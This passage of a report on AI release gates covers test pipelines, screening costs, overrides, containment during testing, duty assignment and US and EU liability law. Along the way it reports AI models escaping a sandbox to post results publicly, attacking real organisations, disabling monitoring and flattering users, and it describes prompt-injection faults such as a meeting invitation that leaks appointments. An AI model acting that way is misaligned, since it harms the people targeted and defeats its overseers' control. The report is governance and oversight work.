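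The release decision is the hardest to hand over to software. A program can compare a score with a pass mark, but it can't check whether the tests measured the fault that matters. The GPT-4o update that flattered users, for example, had good scores. Automatic refusals are much easier to justify than automatic approvals. A wrong refusal delays a product until someone corrects it, while a wrong approval exposes users to the fault and can't be undone once the weights are public. It therefore makes sense to let software block a release by itself but require a person to approve one.

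### From registration to release

Suppose the company behind Heron builds version 2.2, which can read and change the user's calendar.

1. On Monday 2 November the build software finishes version 2.2 and registers it automatically, with one fingerprint for the weights and another for the file of tools and settings. The version starts as untested.
2. The pipeline searches the registry for a tested version with the same two fingerprints. It would find one if the company were only moving an old version to new servers, and the old test would still count. This time it finds none.
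3. A rule sets the level of the test. Fingerprints show only that two files differ, so the software compares the settings line by line with those of the last fully tested version. It finds the calendar tool, and a new tool requires a full test.
4. The pipeline puts the test in the red team's queue, along with the list of differences and a set of test accounts. It also starts an automatic screen, so the testers have some results when they begin.
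5. The release gate stays shut. Heron's servers run only versions that carry a signed permit from the gate, so an engineer can't get around it by copying the files by hand.
6. On 11 November the testers file a signed report. A stranger's meeting invitation can make Heron reveal the user's other appointments. The product director, who is the named reviewer, reads the report and refuses the release.

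The repaired build has a new fingerprint, so it goes back to the first step. The rule behind these steps is short:

```
Run when version V is registered, and whenever its record changes.

gate(V) = SHUT

R = registry record that matches both of V's fingerprints
B = last version of this product to have a full test

if R is missing, or any required field in R is blank:
    alert V's owner and stop

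if B is missing
   or V and B differ in base model, tools or safeguards
   or the screen flagged V:
    level = FULL
else:
    level = SCREEN

if R has no finished, signed, unexpired test at this level or higher:
    queue a test at this level, unless one is already queued
    stop

if the named reviewer has signed "release" for these fingerprints:
    gate(V) = OPEN
else:
    send the reviewer the test report

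Any error or time-out leaves gate(V) SHUT.
```

The gate is closed by default and only one line of code can open it, so a version stays unpublished if the registry is offline, a field is blank or the program crashes. Engineers call this "failing closed". *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for controlling high-impact AI, uses the same principle. It requires each release to have a signed file that lists the model's fingerprint, its tools, any open findings and an expiry date. A version that fails any check stays offline, and a material change cancels the approval.

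It is easy to accidentally build a gate that passes an untested model. If a model returns an error code instead of an answer, Red Hat's tool counts the reply as a refusal. There may be a good reason for this, because some filters block a request by returning an error. But a model that was offline throughout the test would apparently get a perfect score. A company that uses such a score in its gate should first check that the model answered.

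A gate also can't act on a finding that nobody recorded. Pillar Security's *Missing Documented Evidence of Red Teaming/Risk Assessment* gives the example of a critical fault that staff discussed on Slack but never logged. The record would have no blank field and no open finding, so the gate would pass the version. The named reviewer can reduce this risk by speaking to the testers before signing.

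The gate works because it controls the only route to users. A government registry can automatically notify an official or an outside tester that a model is untested, but it doesn't control that route, so the developer can publish anyway unless a host, an app store or the law prevents it. A company also needs a second gate for internal use, which can begin months before public release. If a test expires after release, closing the gate keeps the version from new customers, but someone still has to decide whether to withdraw it from existing ones.

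### Whether release gates work

Companies can already buy release gates. Confident AI's *Pre-deployment Red Teaming Controls* describes one that can block a release unless a matching red-team assessment finished within the past 7, 14, 30 or 90 days. This description doesn't show that the gate keeps faulty models away from users, and there seems to be no independent study of whether any red-team gate does.

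In the closest study, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) designed a gate and tried it on a marketing chatbot that a company was developing for release. Each change to the main code started a set of test conversations, and the gate scored the results on five measures. It rejected a version if any score fell far below its target and held narrow failures for a person to review. A typical run took about seven minutes.

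Over four weeks the gate rejected 2 of 38 runs, both at the very start. In those two, half of the answers that needed a source didn't cite one. The gate approved the other 36, and no approved version failed later, although only the gate's own tests could have shown such a failure. Maiorano also recalculated the decisions without the safety score, and none changed. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a gate can catch missing citations, but almost no evidence that it can stop a dangerous model.

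Much more data is available for ordinary software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves low-risk changes to the company's code and sends the rest to human reviewers. To be approved, a change must pass every check, including a risk score and a review by a language model. The system had examined more than 535,000 changes and published more than 331,000. The changes it examined caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

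These rates suggest that software can tell routine changes from risky ones, which a company needs to do when choosing between a screen and a full test. They don't show that automatic review is safer than human review, because the system picked the easiest changes. Meta can also reverse a bad code change quickly, so it can automate approvals in a way that would be reckless for published weights.

Even in ordinary software, security checks are automated less often than building and testing. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of earlier research, cites a study in which about 70% of active projects used automated pipelines to build and test their code, but only a minority of the projects had explicit security scans in them.

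### What a cheap first test saves

Suppose a company makes 200 releases a year, and 20 of them have a serious fault. A full test costs $150,000, and we generously assume it finds every fault to keep the arithmetic simple. An automatic screen costs $2,000, catches 80% of the faulty releases, and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

A full test of every release costs 200 × $150,000, or $30 million a year, and misses nothing.

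If the company screens all 200 releases first, the screens cost $400,000, at $2,000 each. They flag 18 of the 180 sound releases and 16 of the 20 faulty ones, missing the other four. Full tests of the 34 flagged releases cost $5.1 million, which brings the total to $5.5 million.

Now suppose that 10 of the 200 releases have new base models or new tools, and that 8 of the 20 faulty releases are among them. The company gives those 10 a full test without screening them, which costs $1.5 million and catches all 8. Screening the other 190 costs $380,000. On average, the screen flags 9.6 of the 12 faulty releases and 17.8 of the 178 sound ones, and full tests of those 27.4 cost $4.11 million. The total is $5.99 million, and the company misses an average of 2.4 faulty releases.

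The third approach costs $490,000 more than screening everything and catches 1.6 more faults, so each extra fault costs about $306,000 to find. Testing all 200 would cost another $24 million and catch the remaining 2.4 faults, at about $10 million each. That would be worthwhile only if a missed fault did at least that much harm on average, including harm to outsiders as well as to the company.

The result depends heavily on how good the screen is. The table compares the original screen with one that catches only half the faulty releases, with everything else unchanged.

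| Approach | Cost if the screen catches 80% | Faults missed | Cost if the screen catches 50% | Faults missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full test of every release | $30 million | 0 | $30 million | 0 |
| Screen first | $5.5 million | 4 | $4.6 million | 10 |
| Full test of the 10 riskiest, screen for the rest | $5.99 million | 2.4 | $5.45 million | 6 |

The worse screen flags fewer releases for a full test, so testing costs less. A manager who watched only the budget would think the process was improving.

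The assumption that the screen catches 80% may also be optimistic. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), an earlier study from Meta, ranked code changes by risk and measured how many severe incidents Meta would have avoided by holding back the riskiest ones. Holding back the top 10% would have caught 27.9% of the incidents with a simple statistical model and about 42% with a language model. The simple model had to hold back half of all changes to catch 84.6%. The invented screen flags only 17% of releases. Flagging half would require 100 full tests, costing $15 million.

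Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* for a screen they built for code changes at Amazon's Prime Video. It caught 79% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 93% of its warnings were correct. But these systems predict service failures from computer code, so a company that screens models for harmful behaviour would have to measure its own rates.

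### Big changes that look small

A team with a deadline has a reason to call version 2.2 a minor update. The rule above ignores the label and compares the files, but someone has to list the differences that require a full test, and teams will learn what the list leaves out. A rise in the share of releases that get only a screen, especially just before a launch, is one sign that teams are using those gaps. The company can respond by giving a full test to a few of those releases, chosen at random. If a test finds a fault that the screen missed, the company can add the kind of change responsible to the list.

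The size of a change is a poor substitute for such a list, because a one-line change that gives a model access to email can matter far more than a thousand lines of new help text. When Kurup and colleagues screened changes only by volume, such as the number of lines added or deleted, the screen caught 61% of the risky changes, and 54% of its warnings were correct. A screen that looked only at the structure of the code caught 78%, and 85% of its warnings were correct.

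Changes outside the weights are also easy to miss. Pillar Security's *Incomplete Red-Team Coverage* warns about tests that cover the core model but leave out its tools, plugins and system prompts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Much like the fault in Heron, it meant that a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

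Fingerprinting the settings file catches the company's own changes but not changes to outside services. Suppose Heron uses a search service that starts to return whole web pages instead of short summaries. Strangers now have much more room to hide instructions, but both of Heron's fingerprints stay the same. Running a small set of prompts every day can reveal such a change, because Heron's answers shift even though nobody has released anything. The company should also compute the fingerprints on the live servers, ask suppliers for notice of changes, and mark the test as expired when a service changes in an important way.

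### Ignored warnings and routine overrides

People learn to ignore a screen that raises too many false alarms. When Kurup and colleagues asked a language model to pick out risky changes directly, it caught 78% of them, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. Across their 2,980 changes, that works out to roughly 740 warnings, about 620 of them false.

As products improve, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. In the cost example, 18 of the 34 flagged releases (53%) were sound. If only 2 of the 200 releases were faulty, the same screen would flag about 1.6 faulty releases and 19.8 sound ones, so 93% of its warnings would be false and staff would have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

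A company can spot this problem by checking how long reviewers spend on each warning and how often they dismiss one. If they clear a ten-page report in under a minute, they have stopped reading. The company can help reviewers by merging duplicate warnings, running a second automatic check before involving a person, and showing the exact prompt and reply behind each warning. Making the screen less sensitive would also reduce the number of warnings, but would let more faults through.

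With 200 releases a year, the named reviewer has about four reports to read each week. A company with thousands of releases a year could use a practice from Meta, where software publishes some approved changes after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. This could suit a small wording change to a system prompt on the company's own servers, but it would be a bad way to release a new tool or a set of weights.

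Every gate also needs an emergency override. If attackers are already using a flaw, the repair can't wait nine days for a full test. But overrides can become routine. The clearest sign of this is a growing number of overrides, particularly if the same team keeps requesting them or the reason is always the same. Someone outside the product team should have to sign each override, which should apply only to the named version and lapse after a few days. The full test should still start, even though the release won't wait for it.

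Frequent overrides can also mean that the gate is too strict. Kurup and colleagues explain that Prime Video freezes all code changes for big live events, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. Urgent updates then need special treatment. When most overrides prove harmless, the company should change the rule so that people don't get used to breaking it.

Changing a gate's settings is a less visible way to override it. An engineer who lowers the pass mark from 95% to 90% can release a failing version without asking for an exception. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the gate's choice of tests and thresholds is part of the software a company has to control. The settings should therefore have their own fingerprint and history, and nobody should be able to change them alone.

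### Tuning a model to pass the screen

Engineers who see which prompts a version failed will fix those failures first, and after enough rounds the model may overfit to the screen. It can also overfit if the prompts accidentally end up in its training data. A screen score that keeps rising while full tests find as many faults as before is a sign of overfitting.

One remedy is to keep some of the prompts secret from the people who build the model. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan tests each new frontier release on the company's own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. A developer could hold back a private set in the same way, replace part of it regularly, and limit how many times a team can submit the same version.

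The red team can also check the screen directly by planting known faults in 50 copies of a model. Screening them costs $100,000 at $2,000 each, which is less than one full test. A screen that still works as well as in the original example should catch about 40 of them, while one whose detection rate has fallen to 50% should catch about 25. This would reveal a decline that doesn't show up in the budget. The faults have to be new each time, or engineers will tune the model to those as well.

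### Starting a test without containment

An automatic trigger can start a test when nobody is watching. This is harmless if the model only answers questions, but much riskier if it can run programs. In July, UK AISI staff took three days to notice that models were attacking real organisations. Containment can also fail against a persistent model. In one internal test, an OpenAI model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to post its results on a public website.

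The pipeline therefore needs another gate before the test. Before the model starts, a small program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address and looks for real passwords. If it succeeds at either, the test doesn't begin. During the test, any unexpected traffic leaving the sandbox is a sign that containment has failed and should stop the run automatically. OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement for training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

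Another way to prevent damage is to replace live tools with imitations. In its simulated deployments, OpenAI has a second model write the replies that real tools would have given. The first imitations were easy to spot, so OpenAI gave the second model the original files and a database of past tool replies. A program trained to tell real sessions from simulated ones then did little better than chance. Tests with imitation tools can safely run overnight, but a test that needs real internet access should stay in the queue until someone can watch it.

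## Deciding who answers for a missing or ignored test

A test that needs human supervision can wait in the queue for weeks if nobody is assigned to supervise it. The software can only flag the missing test and block the release. If the company loses patience and releases the model anyway, investigators will want to know who should have acted. The answer needs to be more specific than "the red team", because responsibility for a test involves four duties: starting it, doing it competently, acting on the findings, and telling the people who need to know.

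A company can meet some of these duties and fail at others. OpenAI tested its flattery-prone GPT-4o update before launch but didn't act on its expert testers' unease. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it published the model card 22 days after the release.

### The duties in three common cases

Each duty should usually go to someone who can do something about a fault. The table covers a developer that releases its own model, a company that fine-tunes downloaded open weights, and a travel agency that builds a booking agent on a model rented from a developer.

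| Duty | Developer releasing its own model | Company fine-tuning another's open weights | Travel agency building an agent on a rented model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the test | Head of security, for every version listed as untested | Head of engineering, before anyone outside the team uses the copy | Product owner, before launch and whenever the agent gains a tool or the rented model changes |
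| Doing it competently | Red-team lead, who reports to someone outside the product team | Test lead, who checks whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals and hires specialists where needed | The agency's security lead for the whole agent, and the developer's red-team lead for the model inside it |
| Acting on the findings | Product director, who can hold the release | Product director, who can retrain or withdraw the copy | The agency's operations director, who can remove a tool or switch the agent off. The developer's product director has the model repaired |
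| Telling others | Head of compliance, who informs regulators, customers and the public | Head of compliance, who labels the copy as modified and tells the original developer about faults in the base model | The agency's head of customer service for its users, and a named contact at the developer who gives notice before the model changes |

The fine-tuning company takes on nearly all the responsibility because the original developer may not know that the copy exists. The company should still report any fault it traces to the base model, since every other copy probably has it too.

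The travel agency and the developer have to share the work. Sinha and colleagues point out that parts which are each safe can be unsafe in combination, so the agency can't rely on the developer's test report alone. They add that a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its parts are not. Suppose the rented model occasionally follows instructions hidden in a hotel's web page. The agency can't retrain the model, but it can make the agent ask the customer before every payment. The contract should specify who does what, including the developer's duty to notify the agency when it replaces the model, because otherwise the agency won't know to start a new test.

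### One name for each duty

If five people share a duty, each can reasonably assume that another has done it. Heron 2.1 could miss its test because the security and product teams each expected the other to book it. A committee can give advice, but one person should make the decision and explain it later. In a small company the same person may hold several duties, but whoever decides on the release shouldn't also run the test, because they would be judging their own evidence with a launch date to meet.

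Naming a person can go wrong if the company picks a junior employee who gets the blame but has no power to stop anything. The person named needs a budget, the authority to delay a release, and a deputy to cover holidays. Empowering someone is harder than designating them, and more useful to audit. A new Illinois law will soon require outside auditors to assess a large developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

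An automatic trigger can start tests, but somebody still has to make sure that it works. Suppose an engineer moves Heron's tools file to a new folder. The pipeline keeps comparing the old file with itself, finds no differences, and orders only short screens for six weeks. No alarm sounds because the program hasn't crashed, and nobody checks if everyone assumes that starting tests is fully automated. If the head of security is responsible for starting tests, catching this failure is part of the job, perhaps by comparing the live versions with the list of full tests every month.

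### Which failures break the law

Of the three US state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three mostly punish developers for breaking their own promises or failing to publish documents, while EU law requires the test itself.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Is failing to test a breach in itself? | Other breaches | Highest penalty |
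| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No, but it is a breach if the developer's own framework promised the test | Missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in force | No, with the same exception | Broadly the same as California's | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
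| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026, not yet in force | No, with the same exception | Broadly the same, plus a missing audit from 2028 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties apply to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can fine since August 2026 | Yes | Refusing information or access, or ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

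### California's duties

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The penalty clause, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do either.

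Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. This makes sense when companies know much more than officials, but it rewards vague promises. A developer that promises 40 hours of red-teaming for each new tool breaks the law if it skips one test, while a developer that promises "appropriate" testing and does very little is much harder to catch.

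The law limits this problem in two ways. A framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous abilities, so one that described no assessment would probably not comply. A developer can weaken the promises in its framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will be anonymous, so a customer may read that a model deceived its developer without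 learning which model.

The most prominent incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement provisions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents.

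### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws use the same basic design as California's, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that both give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. Both also require large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state. Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections, but New York did not.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an experienced, independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks. The auditor must get access to all the necessary material. The developer sends a redacted report to the state and publishes it with a summary.

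This should make it harder to skip a promised test unnoticed. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and doesn't have to attack the model, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The law also gives victims no private right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

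Sources differ on when the framework duty begins. DLA Piper says only the audits are delayed until 2028, but an earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly sets 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework too. Developers should check the signed text before assuming they have another year.

### EU fines

A supplier can't avoid the AI Act's testing duty by leaving that duty out of its own policy. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a supplier that breaches the duty intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a supplier that gives incorrect information or refuses access to a model.

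For a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the limit would be €600 million. In California, the same company could pay at most $1 million for one violation, less than seven times the $150,000 cost of a full test in the earlier example. A developer might treat that penalty as the cost of launching on time, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules would also damage its reputation.

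The Act doesn't specify how many hours of testing are enough. A supplier that did no testing would have little defence, so serious disputes are more likely to concern suppliers that did a little testing and called it adequate.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework called for safeguards at this risk level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

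OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the policy. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group, the company had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped world rankings for working alone. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

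The dispute was over what OpenAI's test results obliged it to do; nobody claimed that it had skipped the tests. OpenAI judged both the results and the meaning of its own rule, and explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. If that explanation materially changed the policy, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification, but it required nothing more if the explanation only clarified the policy. A company that wants people to believe it is only clarifying its policy should settle the wording before it has a result to interpret.

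In September the Midas Project made a new set of allegations, this time about disclosure. In its Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control as a category. This allegation is easier to check than the first, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card.

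There is no public sign of a penalty under SB 53 for either allegation. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By the end of September, it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Midas Project cannot itself sue OpenAI under SB 53.

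### California's suit over dangerous testing

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, citing older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance in the caption of its complaint. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had started testing, but the state alleges that it carried out the tests incompetently and then misled the public about them.

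OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not yet ruled.

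The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The state could argue for many more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements separately. It also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. Because OpenAI trains models continuously, an enforceable order about how it tests them could cost it far more than the penalties.

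### A skipped test and negligence

People harmed by a model can sue under ordinary negligence law, even where an AI statute gives them no right to sue. In the US, they generally have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, that it failed to provide it, and that this failure caused their injury.

American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent, a method from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose Heron 2.1 has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that would cost customers $10 million, and a full test would catch such a fault 80% of the time. The test would prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $800,000. It would cost the company $150,000, plus $300,000 in sales lost to the delay. Since the total of $450,000 is less than $800,000, skipping the test looks unreasonable.

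The company might reply that its competitors don't run such tests either, which helps its case but doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owner of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios. A company's breach of its own testing policy can also be evidence of carelessness, but it isn't proof.

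Showing that the skipped test led to the harm is often the hardest part. If a stranger steals a customer's inbox through the email tool, the customer can argue that two days of testing would have found the fault. The skipped test matters much less if the harm came from a rare failure that no reasonable red team would have noticed. Good records from similar tests would help a court tell these two cases apart.

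Plaintiffs are already arguing that testing was inadequate. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven suits in California that accuse OpenAI of rushing out GPT-4o without proper testing and safeguards. The claims include wrongful death and product liability. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

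Personal claims like this might make employees reluctant to accept a named duty. In most negligence cases, though, the employer pays for mistakes its staff make at work. If the head of security asked for another week and the product director released the model anyway, a written record of the request also protects the head of security.

### EU product liability from 9 December

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It works through national laws and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They don't have to prove negligence, so a company that tested carefully can still lose.

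Under the new rules, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, including testing records, once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant might argue that the AI Act's testing duty is such a requirement, but courts will have to decide whether it qualifies.

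A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict this defence. A company that never tested can't use it if a competent tester would have found the fault. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that come from its own updates, so it can't rely on a clean test of Heron 2.0 if version 2.1 added the fault.

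The directive fits the three cases in the duty table fairly well. The travel agency counts as the manufacturer of its agent, and the developer of the rented model can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model also counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier isn't engaged in commercial activity, but a business that builds it into a paid product can still be liable.

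The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone or a purely financial loss. A customer whose letters a stranger merely copied from Heron's leaking inbox would therefore have to rely on privacy law or a contract.

### Evidence against the tester

A test report that describes a fault and predates the accident may be a claimant's best evidence. Boone reports that the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cited the company's own disclosure that its internal agents could disable monitoring, and its research on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should have looked less closely or published less.

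This advice would be bad for most faults. Testing for faults and fixing them prevents the injuries that would lead to lawsuits, and a company that doesn't test can still be sued for negligence. The evidence is most damaging when a company finds a fault and releases the model unchanged.

AI makes that situation common because many known weaknesses have no complete fix. Every company with a language model that reads email could truthfully record that instructions hidden in emails sometimes work. A company's best protection is to record what it did about the problem. For Heron 2.1, the open finding on unrequested emails came with a named person in charge and a rule that Heron must ask before sending. A court could still decide that this wasn't enough, but it would see that the company took the danger seriously.

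Some companies try to keep such reports confidential by having their lawyers commission them, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, after a large data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers a report that a security firm had written for the bank's legal team. Secrecy also hinders safety work, because the engineers who need to fix a fault may never see the full findings. Fear of lawsuits could plausibly stop AI companies from testing, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

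### Arguments over a safe harbour

One answer is a safe harbour that limits what courts or regulators can do to a company because of its own test results. It would protect the company from legal action by the state or by people its product harmed, unlike promises not to sue, which protect outside researchers.

Supporters of legal protection for companies that record faults can argue that testers would write more candidly and that companies would disclose faults to competitors whose models have the same weaknesses. The protection could matter most to a small company, which might not survive a lawsuit over a fault it had honestly recorded.

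The case against broad protection is stronger. Such protection would take evidence away from injured people, who have no other way to learn what the company knew. Unless the law defined "tested" carefully, a twelve-minute scan could also earn the same immunity as a month of expert attacks. And a company would have less reason to act on its findings if they couldn't be used against it.

Legal protection might cover testers instead of developers. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the draft Great American AI Act would have given licensed verifiers a liability shield. This could attract more firms to a risky business, but a verifier that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be credible.

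The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy offers a narrower model. The agency can waive the punitive part of a penalty when a company finds its own violation through regular checks, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and it doesn't stop injured people from suing.

A similar rule for AI could waive a government fine if the developer had registered the test before it began, reported serious findings on time, and either repaired the fault or limited the damage. If Heron's maker met these conditions when it found the inbox leak, it would avoid the fine. A customer whose letters had already leaked could still sue and use the report in court. This would keep most of the incentive to test without leaving victims to bear the losses.

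### Employees who report a missing test

An outsider may never hear of a skipped test unless an employee reports it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a large developer committed to a test in its framework and then skipped it, a covered employee can therefore report the omission even if the model turns out to be harmless.

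Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it. If an employee sues over retaliation, they must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. This shifts much of the burden of proof onto the company, which holds most of the records.

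SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees, so it appears to leave out red-teamers who work on contract. Its list of people a covered employee can safely give information to does not include journalists or private evaluators. A separate California law protects other employees who report violations to the government.

That last gap affects how independent outside testing can be. An outside evaluator has only the access and information the company gives it, so it depends on employees to tell it when a test was weak. A company has to be able to punish leaks, because a careless message about an unreleased model could help an attacker. But if employees can't tell which messages might get them fired, they will probably say less.

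Security red teams reduce such uncertainty with written rules of engagement, which Sinha and colleagues see as a source of mutual accountability. Before a test begins, an AI company could likewise write rules that name the outside evaluator, list what testers may share without asking, and give them a contact for anything else. If the company later wanted to dismiss a tester over a disclosure, a board member with no part in the release could first compare the disclosure with those rules.
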